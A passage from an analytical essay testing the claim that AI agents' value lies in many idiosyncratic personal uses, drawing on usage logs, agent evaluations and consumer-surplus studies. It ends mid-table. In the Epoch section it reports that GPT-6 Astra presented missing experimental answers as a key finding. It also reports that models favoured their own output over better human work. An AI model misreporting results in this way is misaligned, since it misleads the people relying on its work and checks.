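Use is also very uneven. Leisure and socialising account for 26.4% of conversations and education for 20.7%. At work, Iscenko and colleagues found at least 25 users for about 20% of O*NET's tasks. Among those tasks, the mean number of interactions per task was more than five times the median. Each task in the less-used half had at most the median number, so that half accounted for less than a tenth of the interactions. This is evidence against a large tail of use at work, at least among tasks common enough to pass the 25-user threshold. It doesn't show how much the rarer tasks are worth.

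### Time spent and AI use

Iscenko and colleagues also tested whether people in the United States use AI most for the activities they spend the most time on. Time spent explains nearly half of the variation in AI use across the broadest categories, of which there are at most 17, and about 20% across the most detailed ones.

They take this as a sign that AI is a general-purpose household technology, with uses across most of daily life. The relationship suggests that people use AI for much of what they ordinarily do. But the drop from a half to a fifth isn't evidence of a long tail, because we would expect a weaker relationship among detailed categories even if people used AI in proportion to their time. The classifier makes more mistakes in those categories, and the time-use survey has fewer records of each activity. The unexplained variation is also between activities rather than between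 people, so it would be just as large if everyone used AI for the same things.

The exceptions are more informative. The share of conversations about government services and civic obligations is almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. Many of these conversations are about getting licences or paying taxes, fines and fees. For professional and personal care services, which include legal and financial help, the ratio is more than seven to one.

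These tasks take up little of a person's year, which supports the view that much of AI's use is for small, occasional jobs. But many people have the same tasks. Each person may renew a licence only once in several years, yet millions of people have to do it and most of them need similar help, so a task like this can still belong to the common categories of use.

### Whether people stick to their own uses

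Evidence about idiosyncratic uses has to come from following individual users. Yang and colleagues compared each agent request on Comet with the same user's next one and found that the topic usually stayed the same. Users were most likely to stay with productivity, learning and careers, and least likely with travel.

Two random requests have about a 24% chance of being about the same topic. If "most cases" means more than half of all pairs, the ratio for individual users is above 2, compared with 1.09 for occupations. People would then differ much more in the topics they choose than their occupations can explain, as expected under the long-tail claim.

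However, two requests in a row are often parts of one job. If someone asks for flights to Lisbon and then for cheaper ones, that counts as sticking to travel. People could also stick to one topic and still all have the same few uses, as a million students would if they all got help with the same kind of exercise. Comparing requests made a month apart, with more detailed labels, would be a better test, and Perplexity's data cover a long enough period for it.

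### What the choice of websites shows

Music and account management are the kinds of request furthest apart in Yang and colleagues' figures for the five most common websites.

| Kind of request | Share on the five most common websites |
|---|---|
| Music and podcasts | 97% |
| Films, TV and videos | 97% |
| Email | 85% |
| Research | 39% |
| Project management | 37% |
| Shopping for services | 35% |
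| Account management | 28% |

These figures are a poor measure of how varied the uses are. Music requests are concentrated because a few companies provide most online music. Spotify and YouTube alone account for 86% of these requests. Email requests are almost as concentrated, but people use email for a wide range of tasks, such as dealing with a choir's unpaid invoices.

The figures are better evidence about what kind of product could serve these uses. A company that connected its software to five websites could handle nearly all of the music requests, but little more than a quarter of those about managing accounts. The remaining requests need an agent that can navigate sites its developers never planned for, even if the task is ordinary.

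## Testing agents on showcase tasks and on users' own tasks

Usage logs show what people ask agents to do, but rarely whether the results were good enough to use. To find out, researchers have to give agents tasks and check the work. How well agents do in these tests depends a great deal on who picks the tasks.

### How companies choose showcase tasks

A company demonstrating an agent wants a common task that viewers recognise at once and that looks good on film, such as booking a holiday or ordering dinner. The task can't depend on private knowledge, such as which choir members usually pay late.

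Showcase tasks are a poor sample of what people need done, and they can make an agent look either more or less useful than it is. An agent can look more capable in a demonstration than it would be at home because the company can use a tidy account and film again if something goes wrong. It can look less useful because, when millions of people have the same task, somebody has usually built a good app for it already, so the agent can save little additional time.

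Examples picked by users have a different bias. *Every OpenClaw Use Case I Could Find (85+)* (2026) lists uses of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Most come from replies to a post on X. During a winter storm in New York, one person's agent searched for three days for a grocery delivery slot and booked the first that opened. Another agent files photos of a family's documents and can look up what insurance the toddler has. A third sends its owner's cousin articles about Billie Eilish at 3:45 every morning.

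These uses seem much more typical of a long tail than ordering dinner. But people tend to post what is impressive or funny, and the list contains few failures. One is an agent told to earn its own money, which had made $0 and cost $5 by the second day. The list shows that idiosyncratic uses exist, but not how common they are or how often they work.

### A test of advertised uses

Shome and colleagues tested whether newcomers can get agents to do what companies advertise. They first collected 102 consumer products marketed as AI agents, from directories such as Product Hunt and from web searches. They then sorted the advertised uses into orchestration (operating other software for the user), creation (making things such as slides or websites) and insight (research and recommendations).

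They then chose one task of each kind: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how best to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They recruited 31 people who had never used an agent, and each person did two 20-minute sessions with Manus, a general-purpose agent, or Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a browser.

Participants mostly managed their tasks, but the researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were simple and doable. Even so, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. When this happened, Operator generally froze without an error message, and some participants thought they had caused the problem.

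Participants also rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a holiday | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Spending $2,000 | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Making slides | 69.8 | 90.6 |
| Average of the three | 80.9 | 79.9 |

The averages are almost equal, but someone who mainly makes slides would probably much prefer Manus. Each score comes from only 9 to 13 ratings, so the gap for the $2,000 task could easily be chance. The gap for slides is the most convincing.

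The study is good evidence of what goes wrong when newcomers use agents, but it can't show how useful the agents were, because nobody did the same tasks without one. The researchers also chose familiar, quick and emotionally engaging tasks, similar to showcase tasks. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT, and newer agents probably freeze less often.

Many participants wanted to pick their own flights because their preferences about air miles, stops and departure times were hard to put into words. This problem may last longer than others, because a more capable agent would still have to learn those preferences.

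### Four Uber rides

In the autumn of 2026, companies whose services often feature in demonstrations reported how many orders came from outside agents such as Meta's Muse. Agents booked four Uber rides in one week, and their activity at DoorDash and Airbnb was also negligible (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*). In the same week, agents placed about 500 Uber Eats orders, while Uber handled 320 million rides and deliveries (IT之家, 2026, *智能体叫车、点外卖“水土不服”，优步、DoorDash高管称没多少人用*). Agents therefore accounted for about 1.6 in every million of these. DoorDash has received a few hundred agent orders since it first allowed them, compared with nearly a billion orders of all kinds in the third quarter alone (Cross, 2026, *DoorDash AI Agent Orders Total Several Hundred*).

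These figures are strong evidence that hardly anyone orders rides or meals this way. They may leave out agents that use the ordinary website through a customer's own account, but probably too few to change that conclusion.

The reasons people don't use agents for this task affect what the figures imply about agents in general. Agents could still be very useful for other tasks if the apps are already quick enough, or if people enjoy choosing their dinner. TechRadar suggests they do, with a headline about users who don't want to be "hyper-efficient at fun". Distrust would be stronger evidence against the long-tail claim. IT之家 reports that some shoppers fear mistaken orders and unauthorised use of their credit cards, and those fears would also apply to the many private uses that involve money or personal records.

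Comparing groceries with rides can help tell these explanations apart, because a weekly shop is more tedious than hailing a car. AI Founders' *AI agenti objednali za týden čtyři jízdy Uberem z 320 milionů* (2026) cites a study in which agents completed 1.52% of American online orders in October, nearly 10,000 times their share of Uber rides. Groceries led and expensive goods lagged behind. AI Founders concludes that agents take over the purchases that annoy people rather than those an app has already reduced to one tap. If the figure is right, a fair number of people trust an agent to pay, at least for cheap things. But the figure is second-hand and depends on what the study counted as an agent's order, so it deserves less weight than the figures Uber and DoorDash gave investors.

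DoorDash's own assistant seems to be doing better than outside agents. Cross reports that orders placed with it are worth nearly 50% more than other orders. This doesn't show that the assistant is useful, because people with long shopping lists may be more likely to use it.

A failed showcase is therefore good evidence that few people want agents for that use, but only weak evidence that agents aren't useful in general. The evidence against their general usefulness would be much stronger if people also ignored them for tedious tasks that no app handles well.

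### How to test an agent on a person's own tasks

A fairer test would use tasks that people already have. Before trying the agent, participants could keep a diary of every task they did, put off or paid somebody else to do, and researchers could draw tasks at random from each diary. Participants who chose tasks after seeing what the agent could do would tend to choose the ones it does well. Writing tasks down as they come up would also avoid much of the forgetting that affects surveys.

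Participants should also decide in advance what counts as finished. The choir's treasurer might require the agent to match every payment to the right invoice and send no reminders to people who have paid. Without a fixed standard, participants may be tempted to accept a sloppy result because it arrived quickly.

The test has to count the time that people spend explaining the task, checking the result and repairing it. Suppose a task takes m minutes by hand, explaining and checking take c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the user notices every failure and then does the whole task by hand, the average saving is

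minutes saved = p × m − c

The agent saves time only if p is greater than c ÷ m. If explaining and checking take 8 minutes, a two-hour task is worth delegating even if the agent succeeds only 7% of the time, but a ten-minute task needs a success rate above 80%. Small tasks therefore need much more reliable agents than large ones, which is a serious difficulty for the long-tail claim. The difficulty is smaller when a task recurs. If 6 of the 8 minutes are spent writing instructions that the treasurer can reuse, later attempts at the ten-minute task only need a success rate above 20%.

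The formula overstates the agent's usefulness if the user misses mistakes, and understates it if a failed attempt leaves something worth repairing. It also doesn't work for tasks the person would never have attempted, because they would have spent no time doing them by hand. Researchers should still include these tasks, since they are part of what agents do for people, but should report them separately and record whether the result met the standard and whether the person used it.

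### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results against a list of requirements that it would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65% of the requirements on average.

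A score of 65% doesn't mean the agent did 65% of the work, partly because the requirements it met may have been the easier ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these results if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Bad results that look finished can take a long time to check, and a reader who didn't know how to run such an experiment might have believed this one.

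In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). No model met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's general index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. An employer choosing between the two would learn little from the index about which is better for its own work.

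The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution about studies that use a model to judge whether an agent succeeded.

Epoch's test is unusually demanding, and its staff graded the work by hand. No model met the standard on any task, but that result depends partly on which tasks remained in the test. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what agents still can't do, but it makes the test a poor measure of usefulness because it leaves out the tasks where agents help most.

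The scores also measure whether an agent could replace an employee rather than whether it could help one. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save or waste an hour of the user's time, depending on how long it takes to fix.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) studied tasks that the company's researchers had chosen to give to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that the share agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

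These are people's own tasks, but not a random sample of them. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect the agent to manage, so the success rate across all their work could be much lower. They may also have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI cautions. Suppose agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks in both months, and people delegated nothing else. If monitoring rose from 0% to 39% of delegated tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift is unlikely, and better models probably explain much of the real increase, but we can't tell from the overall rates how much.

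An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. If a three-hour task takes 20 minutes to explain and check, a 46% success rate saves about an hour on average. OpenAI's researchers seem to value their agents. In a survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents did not have to act on their answers, and people in interviews also complained about "AI slop", but the result still makes it hard to believe that agents are of little use to these researchers. It is much weaker evidence of how useful agents would be to a choir's treasurer, whose tasks are shorter and who may have nobody to help write the instructions.

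### Perplexity's matched comparison

Neither Epoch nor OpenAI measured how long the same task takes with and without an agent. Perplexity has tried to estimate this from its logs. The company sells Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out longer jobs. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) paired Search and Computer sessions that began with nearly identical requests, and treated each pair as two attempts at the same task. They estimate that the task would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87% less time.

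The researchers estimated the 269 minutes rather than measuring them. Search ran for an average of 33 seconds per session, and its logs don't record how long people spent reading, calculating and writing elsewhere afterwards. But the estimate would have to be more than seven times the true time for the saving to disappear. If it were double the true time, Computer would still save 73% of the time.

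A bigger problem is that two people can type the same words and want different things. Someone who asks Search to plan a budget for a village festival may want a rough idea and stop after ten minutes, while someone who gives Computer the same request may want a finished spreadsheet. If making the spreadsheet by hand would take four and a half hours, that is a fair estimate of the work, but not of the time the Search user would have spent. This seems to matter in the study, because people gave Computer kinds of work for which they hardly ever used Search.

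Matching also leaves out most idiosyncratic uses. Many people might ask for a comparison of project management software in almost the same words, but the treasurer's request, with its list of members and payments, is unlikely to have a close match. The 87% saving is therefore an estimate for fairly common tasks.

Perplexity benefits from a large estimate, and it chose to compare Computer with its own search product rather than with a rival's agent or a spreadsheet the user had set up years ago. Its interest is no reason to dismiss the result, but the estimate depends on judgements about human time that an independent team might have made differently.

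### Assigning tasks at random

Random assignment would solve the problem of people wanting different things. Researchers could take tasks from participants' diaries, with the standards for judging them already fixed, and toss a coin for each task to decide whether the participant may use the agent. The two groups of tasks would then be similar on average, both in difficulty and in what people wanted from them. Researchers could time the work in both groups instead of estimating how long it takes, and they could include idiosyncratic tasks because they wouldn't need to match each task with a similar one.

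The coin toss is necessary because a person can't do the same task twice under fair conditions. Once the treasurer has matched the payments by hand, they would find it easier to do again with an agent because they would already know the answer.

Even with random assignment, participants know whether they are using an agent and may try harder in one group than the other. They may also never get round to some tasks they have to do by hand. Researchers should count those as unfinished instead of dropping them, so that the comparison includes tasks that only get done with an agent's help.

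### What an average hides

Even a well-run experiment can mislead if it reports only an average. Suppose an agent saves one user 300 minutes a week and wastes 10 minutes a week for each of nine others. The average saving is 21 minutes a week, although nine of the ten users would be better off without the agent.

Averages over a fixed set of tasks have a similar problem, because each user has a different mix of tasks. At the success rates OpenAI reported, an agent would complete about 74% of the tasks of someone whose work is 90% monitoring and 10% code for running models. It would complete 30% for someone with the opposite mix. A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of task would give 52%, which is off by about 22 percentage points for each person.

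The mixture of tasks can also change which model ranks first. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks, the reverse of the order on Epoch's own work. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. That is a reasonable way to track the most advanced models, but a choir's treasurer can learn almost nothing from the results.

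Researchers who want to test the long-tail claim should therefore report how many people gained, how much each gained, and on which tasks. They need many participants with several tasks each, because one or two tasks per person aren't enough to tell whether the agent helped someone or that person happened to get easy tasks.

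## Putting a money value on small personal uses

Ten minutes saved on invoices is hard to compare with a recovered refund, so economists try to convert both into money. One method is to multiply the time saved by an hourly wage. Another is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up the technology. The main estimates so far cover generative AI as a whole, mostly chatbots, but both methods would work for agents.

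### Unpaid work and the production boundary

Gross domestic product includes the fee a choir pays a bookkeeper to send its invoices, but it leaves out the same work when the choir's treasurer does it for free. Economists call the line between work that is counted and work that isn't the production boundary. They call unpaid work at home, such as cooking and childcare, household production.

Economists separate household production from leisure using the third-person criterion, which Margaret Reid proposed in 1934. An activity is productive if you could pay somebody else to do it for you. Cooking dinner is therefore production, while watching a film is leisure because nobody else can enjoy it for you.

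AI can shift work from paid services to unpaid work that GDP doesn't count. In a comment that Iscenko and colleagues published with ATLAS, the economist Diane Coyle suggests that demand for paid tax preparation might fall as people do more of it themselves with AI. Those people could be better off even though the fees disappear from GDP.

### Multiplying time saved by a wage

Iscenko and colleagues estimate the value of AI in American homes with a simple formula:

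value = hours of household work × share of time saved × hourly wage × number of adults

The average American spends 17.8 hours a week on cooking, shopping, housework, childcare, gardening, odd jobs and maintenance. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that replacing this work would cost $12.02 an hour. If AI saves 0.5% of the time, each person gains a little over five minutes a week, or 4.6 hours a year. That time is worth about $56 per person, or $14.9 billion for all American adults.

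| Share of time saved | Minutes per week | Value per person per year | Total for US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $56 | $14.9 billion |
| 2% | 21 | $223 | just under $60 billion |
| 2.8% | 30 | $313 | $84 billion |
| 5% | 53 | $556 | $149 billion |

The ATLAS summary says saving 30 minutes a week could be worth about $100 billion, but these inputs give only about $84 billion. A wage of $14.40 instead of $12.02 would give $100 billion. The lower figure leaves out the last five years of inflation, which may explain the difference.

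A bigger problem is that the share of time saved is an assumption, since it can't be measured from usage logs. The total ranges from $14.9 billion to $149 billion only because the assumed share ranges from 0.5% to 5%.

Using one wage for everything also undervalues some uses. Hiring someone to sort out a tax problem costs far more than $12.02 an hour, as Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge. Their list of household work also leaves out volunteering, so the treasurer's invoices would add nothing to the total, even though the choir could pay a bookkeeper to do them.

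### What the browsing study found

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) provide some evidence on actual savings at home in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. They used browsing records from the home computers of over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024, and sorted websites into productive ones, such as search engines and job sites, and leisure ones, such as social media.

Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ in other ways from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly could give a misleading estimate of its effect. Blank and colleagues looked at how much time each household had spent in 2021 on sites that ChatGPT could largely replace, such as Wikipedia and homework sites. Households that had used these sites more were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. They used this difference in adoption to estimate ChatGPT's effect, after allowing for age, income, location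 and the general mix of sites each household visited.

They estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied households' leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left their productive browsing almost unchanged. But people don't seem to have used ChatGPT mainly for leisure. In the half-hour periods when households used it, they spent 80% of their browsing time on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than similar households that never used it.

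The researchers didn't observe how much people got done, so they inferred it from a model. When people spend more time online, they usually spend more of it on both kinds of site. Going by that pattern, such a large rise in leisure browsing should have come with nearly three times as much productive browsing. Since productive browsing hardly rose, the model attributes the gap to greater efficiency, and the researchers' preferred estimate is a gain of 76% to 176%. Iscenko and colleagues report this as a time saving of 43% to 64%, which matches the usual conversion:

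share of time saved = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + efficiency gain)

There are several reasons not to multiply this saving by a wage. Adopters spent no less time on productive sites than before, so their extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, perhaps television or time on their phones. The estimates are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to about 18 times the original level for leisure browsing, and from a fall of roughly 60% to nearly a tripling for productive browsing. Under other assumptions the researchers tested, the efficiency gain is as low as 1%.

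The published gains are also "scaled", meaning the model raises the true gain in speed to a power below 1. This power is about 0.162 at the settings that produce the 76% figure, so a scaled gain of 76% corresponds to doing tasks about 32 times as fast (32^0.162 ≈ 1.76). An average gain that large is hard to believe, so either the model fits badly or the estimated rise in leisure browsing is too high. The conversion to 43–64% treats the scaled gains as if they were unscaled.

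Even a precise estimate would not generalise far. The data cover ChatGPT on home computers up to the end of 2024, and leave out phones and everything people do offline. The method also mainly measures the effect on households whose browsing ChatGPT could most easily replace. We can learn little from it about cooking, childcare, or agents that act without their user browsing. Iscenko and colleagues were right to assume much smaller savings.

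### Asking what people would accept to give something up

Economists can avoid estimating time by measuring consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Small gains can add up to a large surplus. *How much is social media worth?* cites a study of eBay in which buyers gained a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, and $7 billion in total. But unlike an eBay purchase, a request to a free chatbot has no price.

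Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, put a money value on free services by offering people money to stop using them. In their main experiment, they asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for one specific payment, which varied from person to person between $1 and $1,000. The share of people who refuse at each price gives a demand curve. The median value is the price that half of people refuse, and the mean is the area under the curve.

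To make people take the question seriously, the researchers promised to carry out the choice of one respondent in every 200. If a selected respondent had agreed to give up Facebook for a month, the researchers paid them after checking that they had stayed off it. The median value people placed on a month of Facebook was $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the margins of error are too wide to show that the value fell.

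The same researchers also asked hypothetical questions about whole categories of service. The median person wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. Many people need search for their jobs and would have no close substitute, which may help explain the high figure. It is less reliable than the figure for Facebook because nobody actually had to give up search engines.

One advantage of choice experiments for testing the long-tail claim is that respondents don't have to list their uses or say how many minutes each one saves. A person with thirty small uses can imagine a month without the agent, though they may forget some of those uses when deciding how much money to ask for to give it up for that long.

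### The $172 billion estimate

In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put this question to 1,908 American users of generative AI. Each person said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts, from $1 to $500. The mean value was $124.50 a month and the median was about $11. The researchers then multiplied the mean by the number of users:

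$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

If every user valued AI at the median instead, the total would be only $16 billion. Most of the estimated value therefore comes from a minority of users. In an earlier survey that Collis presented, 44% of users would have given up generative AI for a month in exchange for $1.

The mean depends heavily on people who refused the largest offer, $500. About 12% turned it down, and the calculation counts each of them as valuing AI at exactly $500, so they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean. If the seven offers were equally common, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and nearly half of the $172 billion comes from the answers of the 33 or so who refused it. Some of them may have wanted far more than $500, which would make the total too low. Others may have refused without thinking, since nobody was going to pay them.

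The choice of respondents could also bias the result. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 25.5% of them had a paid AI subscription, including subscriptions paid for by an employer. If that is true of AI users generally, about 14% of American adults have a paid subscription. But *Not quite mAInstream* (Bowley and Wadford, 2026) found that only around 3% of Bank of America households were paying for AI. Subscriptions through work could explain much of this gap, but the survey probably also attracted unusually keen users. However, the total counts only users aged 18 to 64, so it leaves out whatever older people gain.

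Iscenko and colleagues note that their range is not completely out of line with the $172 billion. This only weakly supports either figure, because their range spans a factor of ten and covers only household work, while nearly half of the people in the survey also used AI for their jobs.

The survey also can't test the long-tail claim, because it measures only the total value of everything a person does with AI. A mean far above the median shows that some people value AI much more than others do, but those people could all value it for the same use, such as programming.

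A choice experiment could test the long-tail claim that most of an agent's value lies in its less common uses. Researchers could offer half of an agent's users money to give it up completely, and the other half money to give it up for everything except the ten most common uses. If the first group wanted $40 on average and the second wanted $30, the result would support the claim. If the second group wanted only $2, the result would count against it. Both groups should keep ordinary chat, so that the amounts reflect the value of the agent and not of the chatbot.

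### Comparing stated values with real payments

People who can use a free version of AI will pay only for what a subscription adds to it, so the small number of paying households is weak evidence that people exaggerate the value of AI in surveys. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) describes Kirby Plessas, who spends $40 a month on two subscriptions and has used chatbots to plan family parties, adjust cocktail recipes and diagnose a fault in a wine cooler's motherboard. Plessas thinks free AI is good enough for most people.

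Payments may become a better guide to the value of agents. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the same outlet that a future assistant that acts on its own might be too expensive to offer free. If there were no free version, someone who knowingly kept paying $20 a month would presumably value the agent at $20 a month or more. But the payments wouldn't show how much more, or which uses were worth paying for.

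Researchers can also collect bids with real money at stake. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants stated the most they would pay for a week's access to each of four AI models. The researchers then picked one model at random. Participants who had bid at least the cost of providing that model got access at that cost, and the others got no access and paid nothing.

Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the service is worth to them, because their bid doesn't affect the price. Suppose a week of the service is worth £5 to someone. If they bid £2 and the price is £3, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them. If they bid £10 and the price is £8, they have to pay £8 for something worth £5.

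Bids measure what people will pay, which is usually less than what they would accept to give up something they already have. The gap can be very large for free digital services. A study of agents should therefore state which of the two it measured, and shouldn't treat a low bid as proof that a high valuation was false.

### When a few uses hold most of the value

Uneven values are an even harder problem for surveys of individual uses. Suppose one use in 1,000 is worth $5,000, perhaps because an agent finds a mistake in a contract before the user signs it, and every other use is worth $1. The average is about $6, but a researcher who values 200 uses chosen at random will hardly ever get that answer.

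| Valuable uses in the sample | Chance | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | $1 |
| One | 16% | $26 |
| Two or more | 2% | $51 or more |

In most samples of 200 uses, every use would be worth $1, so the estimate would be one sixth of the true average, and the researcher could not detect the error from the sample. The researcher would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of finding at least one high-value use, and about 69,000 to reduce the standard error to 10% of the average.

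A cheaper solution is to sample more heavily from the uses that are likely to be valuable. Researchers could identify these with a quick screening question, such as whether the agent had recovered money, prevented a loss or helped with an important decision. Suppose 10% of uses pass this screen, including all the valuable ones. One in 100 of the uses that pass is then worth $5,000, and a sample of 200 of them has only a 13% chance of missing all of these. Researchers would have to weight the results so that this group counts for 10% of all uses, even though it makes up most of the sample.

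Researchers could also oversample heavy users, which would make an estimate of value per person more precise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how often people use AI is the strongest predictor of how much they value it, and that regular users' median valuation is about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users. Oversampling would help less in finding rare, valuable uses, because someone who uses an agent once a year may use it to appeal against a large bill.

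Researchers should report both the median and the total, and say how much of the total comes from the most valuable uses. In the example, the median use is worth $1, but one use in 1,000 accounts for 83% of the total value. Someone deciding whether to try an agent on one more small job would want the median, while an economist estimating the benefit to a whole country needs the total.

This example would support only part of the long-tail claim. The valuable uses might all be personal and different, so a list of popular uses would miss them. But most of the value would come from a few large successes rather than many small conveniences.

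### Deducting setup, checking and failures

Estimates based on time should use the net saving, including the cost of setup. Suppose the choir's invoices take the treasurer an hour a month by hand. Explaining the month's changes and checking the result take 15 minutes, the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the treasurer does the whole job by hand when it fails. The average saving is 0.8 × 60 − 15, or 33 minutes a month. If the first setup took two hours, the saving in the first year is

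12 × 33 − 120 = 276 minutes

At $12.02 an hour, this is worth about $55. Counting the full hour every month would give $144. If the agent once sent a reminder to a member who had already paid, and the treasurer spent an hour apologising and correcting the records, the value would fall to about $43.

The time saved makes up for the setup time only in the fourth month. A treasurer who gives up after three months has lost 21 minutes. Blank and colleagues derive a similar rule for households adopting ChatGPT. Adoption is worthwhile if the gain in efficiency, multiplied by the time the household spends on suitable tasks, is at least as large as the time needed to learn it. A rare private use may never save enough time to meet this condition unless the agent can set itself up.

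Choice experiments can account for the ongoing drawbacks of using an agent, but not for the time spent setting it up. A treasurer who thinks carefully about a month without the agent will allow for the checking and failures they would avoid. But they have already spent the two hours on setup, so those hours won't reduce the payment they ask for. The experiment can therefore give a fair value for keeping the agent and still overstate the benefit of having adopted it. It also leaves out the time lost by people who tried an agent and gave up, because the lowest value it can record for them is about zero.

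### Benefits that aren't time

Some of the most valuable uses save no time. Suppose an agent notices that an airline owes the user $300 for a delayed flight and files the claim, and the user spends five minutes checking the form. The user would never have claimed without the agent, so the time-saving method records a loss of five minutes, worth about $1, even though the user is about $299 better off.

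The time needed to claim by hand also doesn't set an upper limit on the benefit, as it would if the passenger had known about the $300 and decided not to claim it. The best approach is to count the money recovered and subtract the cost of getting it. An estimate for the whole economy would also have to count the airline's loss, since the claim moves $300 from the airline to the passenger. The agent adds to the economy-wide total only through indirect effects, such as giving airlines a reason to run on time.

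Better quality is harder to value. Coyle's example is using AI to plan a week's meals with healthier ingredients, which may take as long as before. Iscenko and colleagues expect many of the gains at home to be in quality. They also found that around half of conversations about medical, legal, financial and government services take place outside normal working hours. Someone who gets an answer at 10 p.m. may avoid taking an hour off work to visit an office, and the lost wage could be well above $12.02. But the answer may be wrong, or they may have to visit the office anyway.

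Choice experiments can cover all of these benefits, provided people know about them. A user who doesn't realise the agent's meal plans have improved their health won't ask for compensation for losing that benefit. The length of the experiment matters too, because a person asked in July to give up an agent for a month doesn't have to do without it when they file their taxes in April. Multiplying their answer by 12 to estimate a yearly value would leave out the tax help, while multiplying an answer given in April could count it 12 times.

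### Novelty and habit

People may also overrate agents because they are new. If so, the amount they ask for should fall as the novelty fades. Instead, the mean value of generative AI rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that value per user then slipped slightly by July 2026, although growth in the number of users raised the total to $183 billion.

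The small drop could reflect fading novelty, but newer users may also have less need for AI and pull down the average, and students and people with tax returns to file probably need it less in July than in March. Comparing one July with the next avoids the seasonal problem, and the total rose by 58% over that year. Better products could also have hidden some loss of novelty, so the averages can't show whether novelty faded. To find out, researchers would need to make the same offer to the same people several times, starting when they first get an agent.

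Stated values can also stay high for reasons other than benefit. The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment in which many American college students used platforms that they wished didn't exist. A student may want a large payment to leave a platform that all their friends use, but still prefer that everyone left it. The Hamilton Project also describes evidence from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that addiction drives about a third of social media use.

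An agent that sorts invoices seems unlikely to have either effect. An agent that sends job applications is a more plausible case. If every applicant uses one to send hundreds of applications, each may need one to keep up, even though employers have no more jobs to offer. Researchers could check for this by also asking how much compensation people would want, or how much they would pay, for everyone to lose access at once.

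## Looking for the gains in productivity statistics

If agents save people time at work, businesses should eventually produce more per hour. Productivity statistics have an advantage over surveys and usage logs for testing the long-tail claim, because nobody has to list or classify the uses. Many small savings raise output per hour just as one large saving does. But the statistics leave out what people do for themselves at home, and they also reflect many changes unrelated to agents.

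### Tracing one saved hour

Labour productivity is a simple ratio:

labour productivity = real output ÷ hours worked

Real output is output adjusted for price changes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the main American figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. It excludes government, nonprofit institutions and households from both output and hours. The work on the choir's invoices is therefore left out, and would be even if the choir paid its treasurer as an employee.

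Suppose the treasurer's day job is at a bookkeeping firm whose staff together work 100 hours and produce $5,000 of output a week. An agent then saves one hour a week, either at the firm or in someone's home.

| What happens to the hour | Recorded output | Recorded hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | $5,000 | 100 | $50.00 |
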